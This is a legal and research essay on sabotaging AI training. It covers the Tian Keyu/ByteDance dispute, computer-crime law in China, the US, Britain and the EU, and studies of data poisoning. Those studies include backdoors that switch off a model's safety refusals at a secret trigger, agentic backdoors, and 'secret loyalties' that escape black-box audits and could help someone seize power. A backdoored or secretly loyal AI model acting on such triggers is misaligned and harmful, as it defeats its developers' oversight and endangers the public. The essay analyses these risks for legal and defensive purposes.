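Tian gave his fullest account on a podcast on 12 October 2026. He said that a new intern, whom he called A, had targeted colleagues too shy to object, taking their computing resources and stopping their programs. The team complained to its leader without result. Tian then had ChatGPT write a program that froze or stopped A's training jobs, and used it about five times in roughly ten days. He called this wrong and immature, but denied that it was poisoning and said he had never touched anyone else's experiments.

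Less than 13 hours later, former colleagues published a statement of more than 10,000 Chinese characters. Five named people vouch for it, including the first author of LlamaGen, an image-generation project, and two joint first authors of Goku, a video-generation project. They allege that the sabotage lasted from March to July 2024, beginning with LlamaGen and moving to Goku as the company gave that project more GPUs. Engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle watched the training around the clock, and Tian allegedly attended their meetings and adjusted his code to avoid what they planned to check next.

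The acts in dispute differ in how close they come to data poisoning:

| Act | Who says it happened | What it affected | Data poisoning? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping or freezing A's jobs | Tian | Whether the jobs ran | No |
| Adding random noise to the weights of a text encoder | Former colleagues | The descriptions of captions that LlamaGen trained on | Close to it |
| Altering shared training software | Former colleagues; ByteDance's notice also mentions altered code | How models learned and whether jobs crashed | No |
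| Making the order of training data unpredictable | Former colleagues | Whether engineers could repeat a run and find the fault | No, because the examples stayed the same |

A text encoder is a model that turns captions into lists of numbers, and its weights are the parameters it learned in training. LlamaGen trained on those lists. If the allegation is true, LlamaGen's training material was corrupted even though every picture and caption was correct. The colleagues say the trouble stopped when LlamaGen's author downloaded a fresh copy of the encoder, and that nobody suspected sabotage at the time.

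Their statement includes what they say is a record of the code change to the encoder. They also say that login records for one altered machine showed only its owner and Tian, and that they found sabotage programs in Tian's personal folder the next day. This evidence is fairly specific, and Tian's explanation doesn't account for it. For example, corrupting an encoder wouldn't have freed any GPUs for A's colleagues, and LlamaGen used fewer than 100 GPUs.

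However, the people making these allegations worked on the affected projects, and no court is known to have ruled on their claims. Their account also does not fully match the company's, since ByteDance's notice covers only June and July. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026), which sets out the allegations at length, cautions that they are one side's account and that Tian had not formally responded to the new material.

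Tian's own story may also have changed. Huxiu describes a screenshot, widely shared in 2024, in which he apparently blamed somebody else for the altered code. On the podcast he said he had never blamed anyone else or denied what he did.

### Why the award was so much smaller than the claim

The award was about 6% of the 8 million yuan ByteDance wanted. Tian says it matches his three years' pay plus the company's legal costs, and calls it fair. Bloomberg reports the lost wages as a separate penalty. If both are right, the ruling cost him between 500,000 and 1 million yuan.

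ByteDance had sued in tort, but the court found a breach of contract. That alone doesn't explain the low award, because Chinese contract law also allows compensation for foreseeable losses. A likelier explanation is that the court set the sum at its discretion (酌定, according to iFeng's summary of Tian's account), as Chinese judges often do when a claimant has shown that it suffered a loss but not how large the loss was. ByteDance's public statements that the damage had been exaggerated probably weakened its case, although the sum it claimed was far below the rumoured one.

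The size of the loss depends heavily on whose account is right. As a rough estimate, if a GPU costs 15 yuan an hour and a training job uses 500 of them, each lost hour costs 7,500 yuan. Five two-hour stoppages would cost 75,000 yuan. Reaching 8 million yuan would take about 1,070 lost hours, or 44 days. That much lost time is possible if Goku's training failed for months, as the colleagues describe, but it is hard to reconcile with what Tian admits.

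ByteDance would also have to separate the sabotage from ordinary faults. Huxiu notes that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, nearly eight a day, while training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs. A company that can prove someone altered its code will still struggle to calculate the resulting losses if it can't tell which crashes that person caused.

### What article 286 would require

A civil court deciding a claim for compensation doesn't decide whether the defendant committed a crime, and Chinese prosecutors don't appear to have charged Tian with one. Yang (2026), in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”*, therefore read too much into the ruling by describing it as a finding of breach that did not reach the level of a crime. Junze (君泽), in *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), an essay published by Huxiu, treats that idea as something the media inferred from the civil judgment.

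The most relevant offence would be article 286 of China's Criminal Law, on damaging computer information systems. It covers three kinds of conduct:

- deleting, altering, adding to or interfering with a system's functions so that it cannot run normally;
- deleting, altering or adding to a system's data or application programs;
- deliberately making or spreading a virus or other destructive program that affects normal running.

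Each is a crime only if the consequences are serious. Under a 2011 interpretation by China's highest court and prosecution office, a loss of 10,000 yuan is enough, counting direct losses and the necessary cost of restoring data and functions. The sentence is up to five years in prison, or at least five years if the loss reaches 50,000 yuan. For the first two kinds of conduct, the accused must also have broken national laws or regulations, so breaking company policy isn't enough.

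These thresholds are low for AI training. Even the 75,000 yuan in the example above would exceed both if a court accepted wasted GPU time as a direct loss. Tian's lawyer could argue that stopping one person's training job leaves the system running normally. The colleagues' allegations fit the article more easily because they describe altered programs and repeated failures on shared machines. Prosecutors would still have to prove those allegations.

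Article 286 doesn't require the accused to have broken into the system. Han Bing, a database administrator at the Chinese property firm Lianjia, used his access in 2018 to delete the company's financial data. Lianjia spent 180,000 yuan restoring it, and a Beijing court sentenced him to seven years in prison.

It is less certain whether the article covers someone who corrupts only training data. In 2017 a court in Xi'an convicted environmental officials who had stuffed cotton yarn into air-pollution monitors to get cleaner readings. The Supreme People's Court later published this as a guiding case, which lower courts should consult. The case is a useful precedent because the officials changed what the system measured without altering its code. But a judicial rule already dealt specifically with environmental monitors, and no similar rule exists for AI.

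In another guiding case, published in 2020, the defendants had planted pages of gambling advertisements on other people's servers. There, however, the court convicted them of illegally controlling the servers instead of damaging them, because the servers still worked. A defendant who had planted a backdoor in a model could make the same argument if the model performed normally until someone used the trigger.

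### Protection for model parameters

ByteDance's group has had more success protecting a model from a competitor. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a judgment for Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video platform, against the company behind the camera app B612. Both apps had a filter that turned users into comic-book characters, and the court found that B612 had used the structure and parameters of Douyin's model. It held that these were a competitive asset Douyin had built through its own investment, and protected them under the general ban on unfair competition.

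The decision helps a developer argue that the law should protect the value of a model's parameters separately from the program code around them. It would be less useful against an intern, because Chinese unfair-competition law regulates businesses and B612 had copied a working model rather than corrupting one. Such a claim would be much stronger against a rival that paid an insider to corrupt a competitor's parameters.

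### The prosecution of Davis Lu

American prosecutors have charged an insider over comparable acts, though his target was not an AI model. Davis Lu was a software developer at an Ohio company from 2007 to 2019. After a reorganisation in 2018 reduced his responsibilities and access, he planted code that crashed the company's servers, and deleted colleagues' profile files. He also wrote a "kill switch" that would lock out every user if the company disabled his account. It activated on 9 September 2019, when the company put him on leave, and affected thousands of users around the world, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network*.

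Prosecutors charged him with the CFAA's damage offence, and a jury convicted him in March 2025. He faced up to ten years in prison. In August the judge sentenced him to four, followed by three years of supervised release. She postponed deciding how much he must repay.

Lu left unusually clear evidence of intent. The kill switch's name was an abbreviation of "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", the company's list of users, and another program was called "Hakai", Japanese for destruction. He also searched online for ways to hide processes and delete files quickly, according to the Justice Department's *Texas Man Formerly Employed by Ohio Company Convicted of Damaging Source Code*.

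The damage was easy to see as well, because servers crashed and people couldn't log in. Security Boulevard's *Developer Sentenced to Four Years for Sabotaging Employer’s Systems* (2025) reports that the employer's investigators put its losses at more than $360,000 and needed over a year to remove all the code. The alleged attacks on Goku would produce similar evidence, since its jobs kept failing. Damage from the alleged change to LlamaGen's encoder would be harder to prove, because the program kept running but trained badly, which also happens to honest researchers.

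### Why valid access is not a defence to damage

Lu's employer had given him access to its network, and ByteDance likewise gave Tian extensive access. Junze explains that access in such a research group depends on a person's work rather than their job title. Someone who leads a project with more than 1,000 GPUs must be able to log in to training machines and change their software. According to the colleagues, the group's shared storage also let members read and write each other's files.

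An employee like this is unlikely to commit the CFAA's access offence. In *NRA Group v. Durenleau*, a federal appeals court held in August 2025 that employees with legitimate access don't violate the statute by breaking workplace computer policies, unless there is evidence of "code-based hacking" (analysed in Sidley's *Van Buren in Action*, 2025). The appeals court that covers Ohio, where Lu stood trial, had reached a similar result in *Royal Truck v. Kraft* (2020). Two employees misused their access before resigning and wiped company devices so that the data was unrecoverable. The employer lost because it relied on the access offence and both had permission to use the systems.

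For the damage offence, by contrast, the employer's permission must cover the damage itself, as the court confirmed in *United States v. Thomas*. Michael Thomas managed computer operations at ClickMotive, a web-hosting firm. Upset that the company had dismissed a friend, he deleted files, disabled backups and arranged for colleagues to lose remote access after he resigned. Repairs cost more than $130,000. Thomas argued that his job gave him full access and sometimes required him to damage the system, so none of the damage was unauthorised.

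In 2017, the Fifth Circuit rejected that argument and upheld his conviction, noting that the earlier cases he cited concerned access, not damage. Before the FBI contacted him, he had also told his friend that he might have broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

Researchers in an AI laboratory constantly stop jobs and alter shared software, so a court would need to know what the team normally allowed. An engineer who stops a colleague's job because it is blocking an urgent one may be following the team's custom, even if the colleague is furious. Secrecy would suggest that the engineer knew the employer hadn't agreed. On the podcast, Tian distinguished A's conduct from his own, saying that A had administrator rights and acted more openly.

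That remark would hurt him in an American court, where even his own account might support a charge. He meant to stop the jobs, which interferes with the availability of a program, and wanting to protect colleagues didn't give him permission to do it. Five brief stoppages on a few GPUs might not cause the $5,000 loss that would make the charge a felony, but the 500-GPU example above would, with a loss of about $10,000.

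An employer also has remedies that don't depend on computer-crime law. Employees owe a duty of loyalty, and New York courts can order an employee who breaches it to give up pay earned during the breach, much as the Beijing court reportedly did with Tian's wages. This claim is attractive to a company that can prove who altered its code but not how much training it lost, because payroll records show the amount.

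## Backdoors that weaken a model's safety behaviour

Tian Keyu and Davis Lu both had accounts on the systems they used. An outsider who wants to tamper with a model can instead plant documents on the web and wait for a developer to train on them. The most worrying aim would be a backdoor that makes a chatbot stop refusing dangerous requests whenever a user gives a secret signal. No American prosecutor appears to have brought a case over such an attack, and researchers have only partly shown that it would work.

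### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, then the largest experiment on poisoned pretraining data. The team trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The poisoned documents trained a model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase, a behaviour that is harmless and easy to measure.

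A hundred documents weren't enough to do this reliably, but 250 worked at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents contained about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data. On that assumption, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 for the largest.

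The result is much weaker evidence about safety behaviour. Anthropic wrote that it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or for backdoors that bypass safety guardrails, which earlier researchers had found harder to achieve than backdoors that produce gibberish. The team also didn't test whether a backdoor planted during pretraining would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

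In a separate part of the study, the team fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on data that included poisoned examples. The model learned to comply with harmful requests when the signal was present, but still refused them otherwise. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. But an attacker would need a way into the developer's fine-tuning data, which is harder than posting something on the web.

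### Later evidence

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data survive later training. They poisoned the pretraining data of three small models, then used only clean data to train them as agents, which carry out tasks on a computer. The backdoor made an agent issue a command chosen by the attacker. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest model (4 billion parameters) issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts for one kind of trigger and 10.5% for another. The attack succeeded more often on larger models, and ordinary tests of ability showed nothing wrong.

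However, that 0.1% was about half a million documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500 poisoned documents for the less effective trigger, the rate fell to 1.4% in a single training run. The figure of 250 documents therefore doesn't apply to every behaviour an attacker might want.

How model size affects the persistence of poisoning is also uncertain. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, the poison made models favour one company over another. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one roughly eleven times larger kept less than 15%. The two studies planted different behaviours, and both trained only models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

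Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that replacing poisoned examples with clean ones can strengthen the poison's effect. They fine-tuned a small model on poisoned examples alone, and it gave misaligned answers, such as harmful advice, 6.7% of the time when the signal was present, compared with 4.3% before fine-tuning. When they replaced four-fifths of the poisoned examples with clean ones of a similar kind, the rate rose to 15.7% with the signal present but hardly changed with it absent.

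Clarke and colleagues suggest that the contrast with clean examples helps the model associate the bad behaviour with the signal. They tested only fine-tuning, mostly on small language models, and unrelated clean data had a weaker effect or none. Even so, a developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by itself could wrongly conclude that it is safe.

### Hidden loyalties

A backdoor could also serve a particular person. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* uses the term "secret loyalty" for cases where someone has deliberately made a model advance a specific actor's interests without disclosing it. Such a model might need no trigger and could judge for itself when to act.

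Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes the worst case. Once AI systems do nearly all AI research, a secretly loyal model could pass its loyalty on to its successors, which could eventually help someone seize power. The attacker might be a foreign state, an employee or a misaligned AI system. In this self-described rough note, Forethought considers a password that only removes safety guardrails much less worrying, but possibly much harder to defend against. It places the catastrophic risk in the future, when AI matches human experts at AI research.

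The note also suggested that outside audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of January 2026. Four months later, Lamerton and Roger reported in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) that they had planted a secret loyalty and such audits mostly missed it, while a check of the training data found poisoned examples. Their result supports Forethought's proposal that companies keep tamper-proof records of everything a model trains on, which a prosecutor would also want.

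### A hypothetical prosecution

Suppose someone in the United States posts 300 documents on a personal website and several public forums, hoping that AI models trained on them will learn to answer dangerous requests whenever a user gives a secret signal. A Californian developer's crawler collects some of the documents, and the developer later discovers that the signal switches off its new model's refusals.

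The obvious charge is the CFAA's damage offence. As with Poison Fountain, the prosecutor would first have to persuade the court that posting a page for a crawler to collect counts as causing a transmission.

Intent would be clear if the prosecutor could prove the poster's plan. The poster's belief that refusals are censorship and that the model is better without them wouldn't matter, because the offence depends on what the poster meant to do to the model, not why. The poster could still argue that a model that refuses less isn't damaged.

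That argument is weak because the developer built the refusals deliberately and can measure them. A model that refuses 98 of 100 dangerous test requests without the signal, but only 5 with it, has lost a function its owner wanted, which is a much clearer impairment than anything that happened to Tay.

The defence has a better argument about timing. "Impairment" suggests that something sound got worse, but a model trained on the poison from the start was never sound. The prosecutor could reply that the poison impaired the developer's collection of training data, though any large web collection already contains many falsehoods. The prosecutor could also compare the model with the one the developer would have had without the poison. If the poison entered during fine-tuning, the prosecutor largely avoids this problem, because the developer can compare the model with its earlier version.

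Loss is easier to show, since an investigation would quickly cost more than the $5,000 that makes the offence a felony. The statute also lists harms that make it a felony regardless of the loss, including a threat to public health or safety and damage to a computer used by or for the government for national defence. A chatbot that will explain how to make a nerve agent could plausibly threaten public safety.

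### Attempt and conspiracy

If the developer can't show that the poison worked, the prosecutor can charge an attempt. Under the CFAA, an attempt carries the same maximum sentence as the completed offence. Drafting the documents would probably count only as preparation, but posting them where crawlers would find them could well be the substantial step that an attempt requires.

A defendant charged with attempt generally can't avoid liability by arguing that the plan could never have worked. A pickpocket who reaches into an empty pocket has still attempted theft. Someone who posted only 80 documents could therefore be guilty of attempt, even though 100 were too few in the 2025 experiment. For a felony, though, the prosecutor would have to show that the completed offence would have caused one of the listed harms, which means proving what a hypothetical model would have done.

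Both the CFAA and the general conspiracy statute, 18 U.S.C. § 371, prohibit conspiracy, which requires an agreement. Section 371 also requires at least one act to carry out the plan, and its maximum sentence is five years in prison when the planned offense is a felony. A conspiracy charge would suit a group whose members each post a small batch of documents, because no member has to plant enough to create the backdoor alone. But people who post similar documents after reading the same forum thread haven't necessarily agreed to anything. The prosecutor would need messages that divide up the work, or similar evidence of an agreement.

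### Wire fraud

Wire fraud, under 18 U.S.C. § 1343, requires an intent to obtain money or property, which the poster in this example doesn't have. The maximum sentence is 20 years in most cases.

The developer's retraining bill wouldn't fill that gap. In *Kelly v. United States* (2020), New Jersey officials had closed lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge to punish a mayor, and pretended the closure was for a traffic study. The scheme used public employees' paid time. The Supreme Court overturned the fraud convictions because the officials' aim was to cause a traffic jam, and the labour costs were only a by-product. A court would probably treat retraining costs the same way.

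A wire fraud charge fits better when somebody pays for the poisoned data. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a person who lies to obtain a contract payment can commit wire fraud without intending the victim to lose money overall. An annotator who promises honest ratings, reverses them and collects the fee could fall under that rule. If someone who posted poisoned data demanded money to reveal the secret signal, the CFAA's extortion offence would be the more natural charge.

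### The sabotage statutes

The US Code's *Title 18* also contains four sabotage offences that might apply to models with a military use:

| Section | When it applies | Forbidden act | State of mind | Maximum prison term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| § 2153 | War or a declared national emergency | Injuring, destroying, contaminating or infecting war material, premises or utilities | Intent to obstruct war or defence activities, or reason to believe the act may do so | 30 years |
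| § 2154 | War or a declared national emergency | Making these things, or tools for producing them, in a defective way | The same as § 2153 | 30 years |
| § 2155 | Any time | Injuring, destroying, contaminating or infecting national-defence material, premises or utilities | Intent to obstruct the national defence | 20 years, or life if someone dies |
| § 2156 | Any time | Making these things, or tools for producing them, in a defective way | Intent to obstruct the national defence | 10 years |

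All four require a wilful act and also cover attempts and conspiracies.

National-defence material includes "all other articles of whatever description" suitable for the country's defence, along with their parts and ingredients. A prosecutor could call a military model an article and its training data an ingredient. But the definition's examples are physical things such as weapons, fuel and livestock, and courts tend to read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. According to a note in the US Code, Congress added contamination to § 2153 in 1954 with germ warfare in mind, which weakens the argument that "contaminates" covers data poisoning.

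The intent requirement in § 2155 would exclude most people anyway. In *United States v. Walli* (2015), three peace activists had cut through the fences of a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, painted slogans and splashed blood on a building. The Sixth Circuit overturned their convictions under § 2155 because they hadn't intended to interfere with the country's ability to wage war or defend itself. Someone who wants every chatbot to answer every question would have the same defence, even if the armed forces used one of the models. That defence wouldn't be available to a foreign agent who set out to corrupt a model because the armed forces relied on it.

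Sections 2153 and 2154 have a state-of-mind requirement that is easier to meet, but they apply only during a war or emergency. The United States nearly always has declared emergencies in force, many to support economic sanctions, but a prosecutor probably couldn't rely on just any of them. In *United States v. Bishop* (1977), the Tenth Circuit overturned the sabotage conviction of a man accused of dynamiting power lines in 1969, because the emergency the prosecution relied on dated from the Korean War.

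### Proving who wrote the documents

A prosecutor would usually start with the websites' records of accounts, internet addresses and payments, which might quickly identify the owner of a personal website. Forum posts made through an anonymising service are harder to trace, and the site may have deleted its logs before anyone discovers the backdoor. Other people may have copied the documents, so the version in the training data might come from a site the poster never used.

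Writing style is weak evidence, particularly if the poster used a chatbot to write the documents. Drafts on the poster's computer would be much stronger evidence, as would proof that the poster knew the secret signal before anyone had published it, when only the culprit could have known it.

### Proving that the model trained on them

Documents on the web often don't reach a training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates a 0.13% chance that an attempt to plant a comment on a randomly chosen crawled page would succeed. The chance is that low partly because most pages have no comment section. Once a comment has been posted, it has about a 4% chance of surviving text extraction and filtering, on the paper's figures. If the 300 documents survived at the same rate, about 12 would reach the model. Longer documents on a personal website might survive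 more often, but a prosecutor couldn't just assume that the model had trained on them.

The developer's records are the best evidence, if it kept them. The defence would also want to inspect them, and some developers might not report the crime because they don't want the defendant's lawyers to examine their training data. Without records, an expert could try the word-for-word completion test that DFRLab used on a Russian news article, though a failed test wouldn't prove much.

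Researchers have also tried to trace a model's behaviour to particular training examples. A method in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) found the poisoned examples almost perfectly in a fine-tuning set of about 5,000, but pretraining sets are much larger. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) also points out that some tracing methods need information from training that developers of code-completion models don't keep.

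In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compared how training examples and harmful answers would each change a model's parameters. They tested this method on models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code. It ranked an insecure example above a secure one 60.4% of the time for one model and 86.5% for another, compared with 50% for guessing. These rankings could help an investigator decide which documents to read first, but they are far from proof beyond reasonable doubt.

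### Proving that they caused the behaviour

A model's refusals can weaken without sabotage. Reddy and colleagues cite earlier research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instructions made models easier to misuse. If a model has simply become more willing to help with dangerous requests, the defence can argue that the developer's own data caused the change.

A backdoor is easier to connect to its source. If the refusals disappear only after an unusual signal, and only the poster's documents contain that signal in the training data, coincidence is hard to believe. When Hu and colleagues ran a check of this kind, their unpoisoned models never issued the attacker's command, and their poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger. As with purchased data, the best proof would be a second model trained without the poison, but few developers would pay to repeat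 a full pretraining run for a court case. A smaller copy would be cheaper to train, though the defence could point to conflicting evidence on how these effects change with model size.

The findings of Clarke and colleagues complicate this, because the developer's clean data may be part of the reason the poison works. The defence could argue that the documents were harmless until the developer mixed them with its own data, but that probably wouldn't succeed. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a case about a drug user's death, the Supreme Court asked whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. It explained that poison given to a man already weakened by disease still causes his death if he would otherwise have lived. Likewise, the documents caused the backdoor if the model would have been sound without them. An expert should therefore compare models trained on the full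 training set with and without the documents, rather than test the documents alone.

The test works less well with two poisoners. Suppose two strangers each plant 250 documents that teach the same behaviour, and either batch alone would have created the backdoor. Each could deny having caused it, because the other's documents would have produced it anyway. *Burrage* left that situation open, but an attempt charge would avoid the problem.

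### If the developer finds the fault before release

The timing of the discovery affects both the charge and the loss. If a filter removes the poisoned documents before training, no model is damaged and only an attempt charge is realistic. The developer would also struggle to count the filter's cost as a loss, because it would have filtered its data anyway.

If testers find the backdoor after training but before release, the developer can claim the reasonable cost of investigating it and repairing the model. Retraining could cost millions, and the defence would ask whether it was necessary. If the developer could reliably block the backdoor's trigger for a few thousand dollars, it might not recover the cost of retraining. But the developer can't be sure that it has found the only trigger, which is a good reason to retrain.

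Since no customer has used the model, the prosecutor would find it harder to show that it actually threatened public safety. In an attempt case, the prosecutor may need to show only that the completed offence would have threatened public safety.

### How this differs from an artist's or a protester's case

The poster, a Nightshade user and a Poison Fountain participant all put material on web pages and wait for a crawler to collect it. The doubts about transmission and many of the difficulties in proving causation apply to all three.

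A self-help argument is at least possible for an artist who publishes a poisoned picture, because the artist has a lawful reason to publish it and an interest of their own to protect. Someone who posts documents that teach a model to drop its refusals at a secret signal has no such interest. These documents also have few innocent uses outside research, so their content is itself evidence of intent.

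This case differs less from Poison Fountain than it may seem. A prosecutor might find intent easier to prove against Poison Fountain's organisers, who have published their aim, than against an anonymous poster who has explained nothing. The poster's plan is more dangerous because it would help other people do serious harm. Under the CFAA, that danger matters more for whether the offence is a felony and how long the sentence is than for whether there is a crime.

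Intent matters most in an attempt case. If a security researcher published the same 300 documents as an appendix to a paper and a crawler collected them, the researcher would have committed no damage offence without meaning to corrupt anyone's model. A court should therefore want evidence beyond the documents, such as messages about the plan or efforts to get the documents into a particular developer's training data. Otherwise people who study these attacks could face charges for publishing examples of them.

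## The same acts under British, EU and German law

Poisoners may live in Britain or Germany, and AI companies also collect data and train models in Europe. No British, German or EU court appears to have ruled on poisoned training data, and there is little legal writing on the subject. *Data Poisoning as Resistance* (Schöttner, 2026), a set of German seminar slides, names two offences that might apply and notes that there is little information. The European statutes differ enough from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) to change some of the legal conclusions.

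Three acts from earlier sections show the differences:

- An illustrator posts a picture altered with Nightshade on her own website.
- A website owner sends Poison Fountain's faulty code to AI crawlers.
- Someone posts 300 documents meant to teach models to drop their refusals at a secret signal.

In each case, an AI company's crawler collects the material and the company trains a model on it.

### Section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act

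The main British offence is in section 3 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*. It covers a person who does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, knows that the act is unauthorised, and either intends to cause an impairment or is reckless about causing one. Impairment includes interfering with a computer or program, hindering access to data, and making data less reliable. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison.

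A British prosecutor doesn't have to prove that anything was impaired. An American prosecutor who can't show that the 300 documents harmed the model has to charge an attempt instead. In Britain, proof that the company's crawler had stored some of them might be enough for the full offence, if the poster had the necessary state of mind and the other elements were present.

The offence also covers recklessness, which in English criminal law usually means knowing about a risk and unreasonably taking it. A website owner who joined Poison Fountain only to save bandwidth, but realised that the pages might spoil somebody's model, could meet that test. The intent or recklessness needn't concern any particular computer, so it doesn't matter that a poisoner can't predict whose crawler will come.

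It is harder to say whether the poisoner did anything to the AI company's computer. An act is unauthorised if the person doing it isn't responsible for the computer and doesn't have consent from someone who is. The illustrator needs nobody's consent to alter a file on her own laptop, and her web host allows her to upload it. A prosecutor would therefore have to focus on the company's computers and argue that she caused its crawler to store a corrupted file, relying on the rule that "doing an act" includes causing an act to be done.

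The older version of section 3 banned unauthorised modification of a computer's contents, including adding data, and treated any act that contributed to a modification as causing it. Parliament replaced that wording in 2006, with effect in England from 2008. The new version suits attacks that overload a computer, but Parliament may have made poisoning harder to prosecute by dropping the rule about contributing acts.

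English case law on causation somewhat helps the prosecutor. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords held that a man who supplied a syringe of heroin hadn't caused the drug to be administered, because the user freely made an informed decision to inject it. An AI company that doesn't know about the poison hasn't made an informed decision to train on it. But if the illustrator's website warned that some pictures were protected against AI training, she could argue that the company knew the risk and copied them anyway.

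The website owner has a weaker legal position than the illustrator because sending special pages to crawlers looks much more like an act in relation to the crawler's computer.

### Does a crawler's operator consent to what it collects?

An AI company sets up its crawler to accept whatever it finds, which might seem to count as consent. In the closest case, *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon* (2006), the High Court considered a similar argument about email.

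David Lennon was 16 when the company Domestic and General fired him after three months. He used the program Avalanche to send the company an estimated five million emails, most of them under the name of its human resources manager. A youth court dismissed the charge because the company's servers existed to receive email. On appeal, Mr Justice Jack agreed that someone who can receive email normally consents to people sending it, but he held that this consent didn't cover messages sent to disrupt the system, just as a householder doesn't consent to strangers choking the letter box with rubbish. He suggested considering how Lennon would have expected the company to answer if he had asked permission to start the program.

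The same test works well for poisoning. A website owner who asked an AI company for permission to feed its crawler faulty code would expect a refusal, as would someone who asked to plant a backdoor. Even the illustrator would probably expect one if she explained what her picture was meant to do.

A defendant could reply that Lennon sent his emails to a company that hadn't asked for them, whereas an AI company uses a crawler to collect the page. The other judge, Lord Justice Keene, also distinguished the flood from emails that are merely unwanted and don't harm the server. He thought a recipient that hadn't set up its server to exclude those might be taken to consent to them. An AI company that doesn't filter out Nightshade images might likewise be taken to consent to them, at least if it collects too few to affect the model.

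*Lennon* is useful but limited authority, because the court applied the old wording and decided only that there was a case to answer. The prosecution still had to prove that Lennon knew he had no consent, and the present section 3 also requires that knowledge. Lack of it could be the illustrator's best defence, since she may honestly believe that she can do what she likes with her own picture.

### Serious damage, toolmakers and reform

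Section 3ZA covers unauthorised acts that cause serious damage, or a significant risk of it, to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security. The person must intend the damage or be reckless about it. The maximum sentence is 14 years, or life if the act causes or risks serious damage to national security, or serious damage through death, illness or injury.

This section could apply to the backdoor. The act needn't cause the damage directly or be its main cause, so the poster couldn't escape liability just because someone else used the signal to get instructions for a weapon. The prosecutor would still have to show that the risk was significant. If nobody else knew the signal and the model could provide little dangerous information, the risk might be small. It would be much greater if the poster had shared the signal on a forum and the model could help someone make a nerve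 agent.

Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 could apply to people who make poisoning tools. It is an offence to supply an article, including a program or data, believing that it is likely to be used to commit an offence under section 3. Poison Fountain's organisers could fall under this rule if serving the poison is itself such an offence.

British courts can hear a section 3 case if the accused was in Britain at the time, even if the computer was in California. They can also hear one against a foreigner if the computer was in Britain.

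Security researchers have long complained that the Act makes no allowance for them. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defence for people who find and report vulnerabilities. In July 2026 the official online text of the Act listed no outstanding changes to section 3. Such a defence could protect a researcher who carefully tests whether a live chatbot learns from false feedback, but it wouldn't help any of the three people here.

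### System and data interference in EU law

*Directive 2013/40/EU*, on attacks against information systems, sets minimum rules that member states must write into their own criminal law, though they may go further. Nobody can be convicted under the directive itself. Denmark isn't bound by it.

Two of its offences could apply to poisoning:

| | Forbidden result | How the person causes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
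| Article 4, system interference | Serious hindrance or interruption of a system's functioning | Inputting, transmitting, damaging, deleting, deteriorating, altering or suppressing data, or making it inaccessible |
| Article 5, data interference | A change to data on a system, or loss of access to it | Deleting, damaging, deteriorating, altering or suppressing the data, or making it inaccessible |

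Poisoners usually add data. Article 4 lists inputting data but article 5 does not, so to use article 5, a prosecutor would probably have to argue that the poisoner altered the model's parameters, which seem to fit the directive's broad definition of computer data.

A backdoor could therefore fall under neither offence. Article 4 covers the poster's method, but the model keeps running normally, so it is hard to argue that its functioning has been seriously hindered. Article 5 doesn't require any hindrance, but a court would have to accept that the poster altered the parameters even though the company ran the training. Poison Fountain's pages raise the same problem, and they have no proven effect on any model. However, member states must also punish attempts at both offences, which could cover a poisoner who intended the forbidden result and failed.

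The directive requires criminal penalties only for cases that aren't minor. States may treat a case as minor if the damage or risk is insignificant, as it surely would be if an illustrator poisoned one picture in a training set of billions.

Both offences also require the person to act "without right". The directive defines this as conduct that the owner or another right holder of the system hasn't authorised, or that national law doesn't permit. A "right holder" is someone with rights in the computer system, so an artist doesn't become one by owning the copyright in a picture stored on it.

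Read literally, the "or" in that definition would make an act "without right" if the owner hadn't authorised it, even if national law allowed it. On the Cyber Policy Portal's more sensible reading, either the owner's authorisation or permission under national law is enough to avoid liability. A poisoner with a valid defence under national law would then not be acting without right.

### What the copyright opt-out changes

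EU copyright law gives artists a means of objecting that American law lacks. Under article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. But rights holders can opt out by expressly reserving the right, and for online material the reservation must be machine-readable. Lawmakers wrote the EU's AI Act on the assumption that these rules cover the training of general-purpose models.

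If the illustrator hasn't opted out, the company may generally copy her picture without asking. That permission doesn't oblige her to supply an unaltered picture, and neither does fair use in the United States. But it makes poisoning harder to defend as self-help, because she could have objected lawfully by adding a few lines to her website. A Nightshade alteration doesn't itself count as an opt-out, because it is meant to go unnoticed.

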